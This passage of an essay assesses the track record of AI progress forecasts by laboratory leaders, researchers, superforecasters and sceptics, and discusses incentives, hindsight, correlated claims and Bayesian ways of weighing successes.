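| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All the forecasters thought the Olympiad result unlikely. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI, but he did no better than the specialists. Yudkowsky did best, though his lead on a single question means little. The institute's later review covered four questions about AI test scores, including the Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Knowledge of the subject helped, but both groups underestimated the speed of progress.

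Outsiders have also been too optimistic. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford who later worked at OpenAI, published probability forecasts for 2017 and graded them himself. He gave a 70% chance each to a program playing *Montezuma's Revenge* better than people and to impressive transfer learning, and he marked both wrong. His forecasts of average Atari scores were correct. He graded quite strictly, counting unclear results against himself.

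*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a permanent panel, set up that year by the Forecasting Research Institute, that surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public every month. Some of the specialists work in industry, so the panel does not cleanly separate insiders from outsiders.

Many of LEAP's questions ask experts to predict what the panel will conclude later. This avoids settling on a test for AGI now, but it makes the answers easy to misread. The institute first reported a 23% probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. After a reader objected, it explained in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert predicted 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to what had happened. An expert could be certain that rapid progress would not happen and still give that answer.

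The panel's dates for AGI are much later than those of the laboratory leaders. In the institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel had to imagine a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than Legg's "minimal AGI". This explains some of the gap of about 20 years between their dates, but probably not all.

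The institute has since reported that, judging by recent test results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is consistent with the Olympiad result and the 2022 survey. However, the evidence comes from tests that a computer or an examiner can mark, where AI improves fastest, so it is weaker evidence of progress across the whole range of work in the panel's definition of AGI.

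### Sceptics' predictions

Few sceptics put dates on their predictions. One who did is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, who published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it himself every year. He wrote it less than six months after Sutskever sent Musk his three-year predictions, and the two sets cover two of the same subjects.

- Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" by July 2020. Brooks thought that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and so far he has been right.
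- Sutskever expected convincing chatbots by July 2020. Brooks thought that nobody would demonstrate one that could keep track of a long conversation and avoid obvious repetition before 2023. ChatGPT came out a month before 2023 and roughly met his description.

Brooks, an outsider to OpenAI, was more accurate on both. He had spent decades building and selling robots, so he knew how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a product.

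Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has a more mixed record. In 2024 Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Musk did not take the bet, which Marcus would almost certainly have won. But in 2022 Marcus had listed five things he did not expect AI to do by 2029, including converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By early 2026 AI systems had done this for several long and difficult proofs. Marcus had specified a system that could convert any proof, so his forecast hasn't clearly failed, but such a system now looks likely before 2029.

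People who work at laboratories can be pessimistic about AI progress too. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves if someone pushes the table. He thought even "GPT-5000" would fail. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His claim about what the method could ever do failed much sooner than Marcus's predictions, which were for specific dates.

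### Recent forecasts from the laboratories

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and how its parts should fit together.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's software, his forecast had plainly failed by the September deadline. That April, Google's chief executive had put AI's share of the company's new code at a little over 30%, and many firms used AI much less. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, examined the claim that month and concluded it was probably false on the most natural reading,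 even for Anthropic.

Anthropic's own figures support Greenblatt. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026. If the share was still below 90%, as the wording suggests, the forecast was late even inside the company that made it, with a lateness ratio above 2.3. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Few outsiders expected it to rise so fast, and anyone who had ignored Amodei for exaggerating would have been badly unprepared.

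OpenAI's next target was a goal rather than a forecast. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and warned that it might "totally fail". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

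At face value, OpenAI met its own goal on time, with a ratio of 0.9. But the company also chose the measurements and judged the result, and Altman's announcement had not explained exactly what an intern must be able to do. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In an independent test that summer, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's agents work on two unpublished research questions, as described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The test does not refute OpenAI's claim, because its tasks were more open-ended than those in OpenAI's definition and it used another company's model.

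### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster people most often cite as proof that insiders predict better, published his best-known early forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He worked there from 2022 to 2024.

"What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He expected large models that could handle images as well as text, engaging chatbots that companies would build from them, and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. He wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT, and it was broadly right. He underestimated progress on the board game Diplomacy, expecting AI to match human experts in 2025, whereas Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He was also too quick to expect AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories.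 Jonny Spicer, who did not help write the scenario, reviewed its claims in early 2025 and judged most of them at least partly correct.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The authors graded their own predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, while most of their less measurable predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best published score that August was about 75%.

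A pace of 65% implies a lateness ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. If the pace stayed constant, the events the authors placed at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. It may change, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The authors had never thought 2027 was the most likely year for all of these events. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they published, and by November 2025 he said "around 2030". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, they complained that news reports about their changes contained substantial errors. They moved their dates earlier again in the spring of 2026. Because they publish each revision, their forecasts are easier to check than those of most laboratory leaders, but a reader has to decide which of several dates to judge them by.

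### Direction and dates

Insiders have been better at predicting what AI would do than when it would do it. Amodei was right that AI would soon write a great deal of code, and Sutskever was right in 2017 that chatbots and mathematical proof would advance quickly, but both expected these things too soon. Since about 2020, surveyed researchers and superforecasters have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was, at least in language, programming and mathematics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly judges company leaders to be among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

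Insiders also made smaller errors in these subjects. Sutskever's date for AI settling an old mathematical question was more than five years too early. The 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of producing theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066. That is a harder test, but their date is probably decades too late. Neither group did well in robotics. OpenAI's forecasts for the robot hand were far too early, and the 2016 researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022.

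Armstrong and Sotala's paper offers a plausible reason for this pattern. People tend to predict well when they get quick feedback, and laboratory staff see every week whether larger models work better. But the paper also cites evidence that people estimate how long a project will take more accurately when they are not working on it. An engineer at OpenAI may therefore predict what the company will achieve better than an outsider would, but still be too optimistic about when.

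All of this rests on very few independent cases. ChatGPT reached five survey milestones at once, so the researchers' errors on them were largely one error, which was to underestimate language models. A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Five results with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. The Olympiad, the Putnam and the code forecast came later, but they also depend on language models continuing to improve. Insiders who believed in scaling were right about one very important trend, and that success has made many of their forecasts look good together.

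Insiders also disagree among themselves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that people in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They also point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to measure anyone's accuracy properly.

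The next big disagreement is whether AI will rapidly accelerate its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. This would be a better test than most of whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, because both groups faced the same questions at the same time, but the researchers also disagreed about when explosive growth might happen.

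Brundage and Marcus have arranged a more precise test. In December 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from understanding a new film to making a Nobel-worthy discovery, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. The loser will give money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus.

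## How much weight such plans deserve as evidence

Judges will settle Brundage and Marcus's bet after the end of 2027, but investors and governments have to decide how much to trust a laboratory's roadmap long before anyone can check it. The old plans help them only if the accuracy of a forecast from 2017 indicates how accurate current forecasts will be, and writers on the subject disagree about whether it does.

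### Three positions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, thinks insiders' predictions deserve a lot of weight. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published that June, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. In his view, they had predicted the previous few years correctly because they trusted the trend lines when others called them crazy. He left open whether they would also be right about the next few years.

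The best argument for giving such plans weight is that laboratory staff see results before anyone else does. Internal Tech Emails published a text message in which Altman told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that OpenAI had done the research for a model as good as GPT-4 at a fiftieth of the cost. The site dates the message to 31 August 2022, which must be wrong, because the two men were also discussing paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, which launched that November. They probably wrote in December 2022 or January 2023, before the public had seen GPT-4. In July 2024 OpenAI began selling GPT-4o mini, which did about as well as the original GPT-4 on many tests, for at most a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. An outsider could have guessed that prices would fall, but not that OpenAI already had a method for cutting costs.

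Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from late 2024. They conclude that industry leaders are not much better informed than other people and that vested interests heavily influence what they say. Leaders had assured everyone that making models larger would keep working for years. Within weeks of three news reports about problems with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, many insiders, including Sutskever, were saying something different.

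The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good forecaster should change his mind after disappointing results, and these came from private training runs that outsiders could not see. *Is AI progress slowing down?* also cites a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars, which shows how badly executives can misjudge a technology they are selling, although many of those executives ran car companies rather than AI labs. Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, but they relied on general research into human judgement, not on a count of executives' forecasts.

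In *Timing Technology*, the writer Gwern Branwen takes a third position, about technology in general. On his view, a plan is good evidence of what people will eventually build but poor evidence of when they will build it or which organisation will do it. He revisited Stewart Brand's 1987 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers had described much of what became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. He found their expectations remarkably accurate, but very few of the people in the book became rich from them. They were a few years too early or too late, and others made the profits. General Magic, a company from 1989, had an almost identical vision of small networked touchscreen devices, but Apple and Google won the smartphone market.

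Sarma and colleagues come close to Branwen's position on AI. They rate trends in compute and capital investment, and the general shift towards earlier AGI dates, as highly robust signals. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium and specific dates as low. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted outcomes.

OpenAI's record fits Branwen's position best if "what" means the abilities AI would gain, not the method. Sutskever named chatbots and mathematical proof in 2017, and both arrived, but he expected self-play to lead to AGI.

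### Plans that nobody can read

Anyone reading OpenAI's early emails today knows that the company became famous. If OpenAI had closed in 2019, Musk would almost certainly not have sued it for $150 billion, and without his lawsuit most of the emails would still be private.

Similar evidence is missing for Vicarious, a company that started in California in 2010, the year DeepMind opened, and also planned to reach general intelligence by learning from the brain. Musk invested in both companies. In 2013, Vicarious won attention for a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out bots. Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million, mainly for its robotics. No court has published its founders' emails, so nobody can check whether they were as confident as DeepMind's founders or had equally good reasons.

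A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 laboratories each write a plan, and each plan has a 10% chance of looking right ten years later through luck alone. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one looks right is

1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If 20 laboratories each publish a plan with a one in ten chance of looking right by luck, two will look right on average, and a reader who sees only those two cannot tell luck from foresight. Even with seven laboratories, at least one lucky success is more likely than not. That chance falls if the laboratories copied one another's plans, because the plans would then mostly succeed or fail together.

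The same thing can happen inside a single laboratory. People remember Amodei's note about compute because it matched later developments, but he wrote it at a company with dozens of researchers, and outsiders have seen very little of what the others believed that year.

Branwen adds that survivors look safer in retrospect than they were. Google's founders tried to sell their search engine to AltaVista, Excite and Yahoo, and took about four years to find a way to make serious money. OpenAI also came close to failure when its main donor threatened to stop paying in September 2017. Its technical plans would have been no better or worse if he had done so and the laboratory had closed.

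The litigants' choice of documents probably matters less for technical forecasts. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to show that the founders had broken their word. Neither gained much by hiding a bad prediction about robots, and OpenAI published several. But redaction can remove the reasoning behind a forecast. The 2024 copy of Musk's "0%" email was heavily redacted, according to Internal Tech Emails. The full text compares OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which Musk considered hopelessly behind his own. He seems to have based his AI forecast at least partly on an analogy with rockets, which is weaker support than readers of the redacted copy might have assumed.

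### What the author wanted from the reader

Sutskever's July 2017 email was partly a request for money. He told Musk that the processors, staff and special chips OpenAI needed would require a lot of capital. With the funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Almost every forecast in the email made the investment look more attractive, including the predictions that hardware would improve tenfold each year, that AGI might arrive within a few years and that it would cost no more than $10 billion.

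Yet he also told Musk that several key ideas were still missing and that odd tactics could beat the Dota bot. These admissions are more credible than the rest of the email because they did not help him get the money.

Ten weeks later, Sutskever and Brockman described their beliefs differently in a message explaining why they could not accept Musk's terms, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They wrote that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it seemed so hubristic. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and compared this to AI experts dismissing safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They added that they had not told the full truth during the negotiation. Someone who truly expected a serious chance of AGI by 2021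 would probably have thought harder about who would control it. Still, this doesn't prove that Sutskever exaggerated in July, since people often believe something is possible without thinking through what it would mean.

Private notes reveal motives that emails to a donor leave out. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported from the trial that Brockman wrote the title question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* adds that he had owned shares in Cerebras, the chip company he wanted OpenAI to merge with or buy. He testified that he had told colleagues about the shares but had not told Musk directly. If he already held them in 2017, his enthusiasm for Cerebras chips is weaker evidence of their technical merit. The journal is good evidence of what Brockman wanted, but much weaker evidence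 of whether he was right about AI.

Laboratories also use forecasts to recruit. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Three days later, in a welcome message to the new staff, he wrote that their rivals outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, but added, "I like the odds." In February he told Brockman that they must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He may have meant both statements, but anyone who read only the welcome message would have thought him much more confident than he sounded in February.

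People who no longer have to raise money for a laboratory sometimes sound more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy, who had left OpenAI, thought public demonstrations and benchmark contests mostly reflected narrow optimisation. He said AI agents were a promising idea but far from reliable in practice, while many other AI leaders were much more optimistic. This contrast is consistent with incentives inflating forecasts. However, people who stop believing in early arrival dates may also be more likely to leave. Kokotajlo, moreover, left OpenAI without becoming much more cautious.

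Incentives can push forecasts down as well as up. Companies have a reason to set low revenue targets, because missing a target disappoints investors, and Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2026 was less than half of what it achieved. A reader therefore has to ask what each forecaster gained from a particular claim. That incentive is a reason to discount the claim only if the forecaster would have made it without believing it.

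### Forecasts that help to cause their result

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as their example of a forecast that influenced what it predicted. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies later adopted the trend as a target, and the American industry association built its 1994 technology roadmap around it. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to the trend would fall behind.

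AI laboratories can do the same with compute. A laboratory predicts that larger models will work better, raises money on that prediction and buys the processors. When the compute used for the largest models rises, the forecast has come true partly because the laboratory made it. Musk's pessimism also had some of this effect. Altman first responded to the 0% estimate by asking for a meeting about how to "increase that percentage".

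But while OpenAI could buy the processors for GPT-3, it could not make the model's loss fall as the model grew. That depended on facts about text and neural networks that nobody controlled. Japan's Fifth Generation planners were just as convinced, but their money produced machines that could make inferences quickly and could not hold a conversation. Self-fulfilment therefore greatly weakens forecasts of spending, data centres and staff as evidence, but it has much less effect on forecasts of what the resulting systems will be able to do.

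Investors read the laboratories' forecasts before they invest, so their investment is not independent evidence. This weakens one of the signals that Sarma and colleagues rate most highly, capital investment, which they treat as the informed bets of people with money at stake.

A company's plan to build a data centre is reliable evidence that it will build one if it has the money, whether or not its managers are good at predicting the future. But carrying out that plan is only weak evidence that the managers can judge how the next decade will go.

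### Vague wording and hindsight

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. In early 2025 he wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He could have been moving the date while keeping the same two or three years, or predicting a different milestone, since doing original science is different from talking like an educated person. Both readings are fair because he did not say how to test either claim.

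Armstrong and Sotala warn that putting such statements in observable terms often increases uncertainty, because the observable version rules out fewer futures than the original seemed to. Once someone specifies what an hour's conversation must include, Amodei's first statement implies much less about jobs, science or the economy than many listeners probably assumed.

Knowing the outcome makes it harder still to read old wording fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think that the ending it was told had been likely all along. Readers of Sutskever's email have the same problem with "convincing chatbots", since they can hardly avoid thinking of ChatGPT.

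One way to guard against hindsight is to check how well-informed people understood a plan at the time. Karpathy had worked at OpenAI until the month before Sutskever's email. Six months after it, he still thought OpenAI would take a long time to develop a product and recommended that it join a car company. If he did not see a chatbot business coming, the phrase in the email probably conveyed less in 2017 than it seems to now.

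### Claims that rise and fall together

Sutskever made about ten predictions in the July email, but they are not ten separate tests of his judgement. The dates for robots, theorems, programming contests and AGI all depended on hardware becoming ten times faster each year. When chips improved much more slowly, most of the dates slipped together. With an average correlation of 0.5 between the claims, the formula for overlapping evidence gives

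10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8,

so the ten are worth slightly less than two independent predictions. The figure of 0.5 is a guess, but almost any plausible value leaves far fewer than ten. This protects Sutskever as well as limiting his credit, because his misses were not independent errors either.

People's views can be dependent in the same way. Sutskever, Amodei and Karpathy all came to believe in scale, but they had worked at the same small company and read the same results. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share friends and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. Elsewhere they say that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. That seems to give the agreement a little too much weight, since traders read the surveys and survey participants read news about the models.

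A paper that repeats an earlier finding can also be mistaken for separate support, so one error may be counted twice. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues quotes Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' dates for AI were indistinguishable from other people's, ten years after Grace traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, and the people who checked it did not catch the mistake.

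### How far one success should move belief

Bayes' theorem shows how these problems change the value of a success. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If good forecasters get half of their bold predictions right and poor ones get a tenth, one success has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the claim that a laboratory's leaders are good at forecasting AI. A reader who gave that claim a 20% chance starts with odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 5 raises the odds to 1.25, which is a probability of about 56%.

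That is correct if the reader chose the prediction before knowing how it turned out. Suppose instead that the leaders made ten independent predictions and an admirer repeats one that succeeded. Good forecasters would almost certainly have had at least one success, but poor forecasters would also have had a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one. The ratio falls to about 1/0.65, or 1.5, so the reader should raise their estimate only from 20% to 27%.

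| Belief before the success | After it, with a ratio of 5 | After it, with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 7% |
| 20% | 56% | 27% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |

A reader can recover most of the lost information by also asking for the failures. Each failure has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Three successes and seven failures have a combined ratio of 5³ × 0.56⁷, or about 2, which raises the belief from 20% to 34%. With two successes and eight failures, the ratio is 0.23 and the belief falls to 5%, even though an admirer could cite the same brilliant prediction from either record.

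### Whether these discounts excuse ignoring everything

Someone who disliked a forecast could use these doubts to dismiss it whatever the outcome. A sceptic who counts every failed forecast against the laboratory, but attributes every successful one to luck, bias, vagueness or the laboratory having enough money to make it come true, has stopped learning from evidence. A suspected motive alone is a weak reason to dismiss a forecast, because anyone can invent a motive for any speaker.

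Even a success with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 still counts in the laboratory's favour, and the ratios of independent successes multiply. Six of them have a combined ratio of about 11, enough to raise a belief from 20% to 74%. A sceptic who accepts the discount has to accept that result too, and should be able to say in advance how many successes would be enough, because if no number would be, the discount is only an excuse for dismissing the evidence.

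The same discounts apply to critics of AI forecasts. People who think the forecasts are worthless often quote Simon's chess prediction, which they choose because it failed, just as admirers choose predictions that succeeded. Critics also have audiences to please, because they sell books and newsletters.

Some of the evidence can be taken almost at face value. Legg's yearly posts were public from the start. Sutskever's hiring plan of July 2017 gave a headcount for each of the next three Januaries, so there is little doubt about what he meant. Altman had nothing to gain when he conceded to Musk that OpenAI was executing too slowly.

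### Tests for a new roadmap

A roadmap deserves more weight if its author gives a probability. An author who writes "we will" or "we might" can claim credit for a success and excuse a failure, whereas a 70% forecast can be scored either way. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how their dates would change under different investment or policy choices. That would have helped with the July email, which did not say what to expect if OpenAI never got its 5,000 processors.

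The author should also set the criterion in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to check once someone has chosen the projects. Checking the second requires an agreed way to measure research, and most of the data is available only to the laboratories.

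A costly commitment shows that a forecaster believes the forecast. Brockman pointed out in August 2017 that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which OpenAI later let him keep. Sincere people can still be wrong, as Lenat was for more than 30 years. A company's spending is a weaker signal than a person's, because executives mostly risk their investors' money.

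| Test | Sutskever's email, 2017 | Legg's post, 2009 | Brundage and Marcus's bet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | None | A full distribution | At least 91% for Brundage, implied by the stakes |
| Fixed criterion | None for its predictions about AI | Only "roughly human level" | Eight of ten listed tasks |
| Costly commitment | Had given up higher pay | Co-founded DeepMind the next year | $20,000 against $2,000 |
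| Independent grading | None arranged | None arranged | A panel of judges |

(Brundage pays ten times as much if he loses, so on money alone the bet makes sense for him only above 20/22, or 91%. Since the money goes to charity, he may be less sure than that.)

Finally, someone other than the author should do the grading, and should not depend on the author for money or access. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to the LMArena website that differed substantially from the version it released to the public.

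Sceptics' predictions also need outside graders. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu first set out his own possible biases. In 2022 he had reviewed well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that both their reasoning and their results were generally wrong. Checking a forecaster's reasoning takes longer than checking predictions against their dates, but it helps to separate those who understood the subject from those who were lucky.
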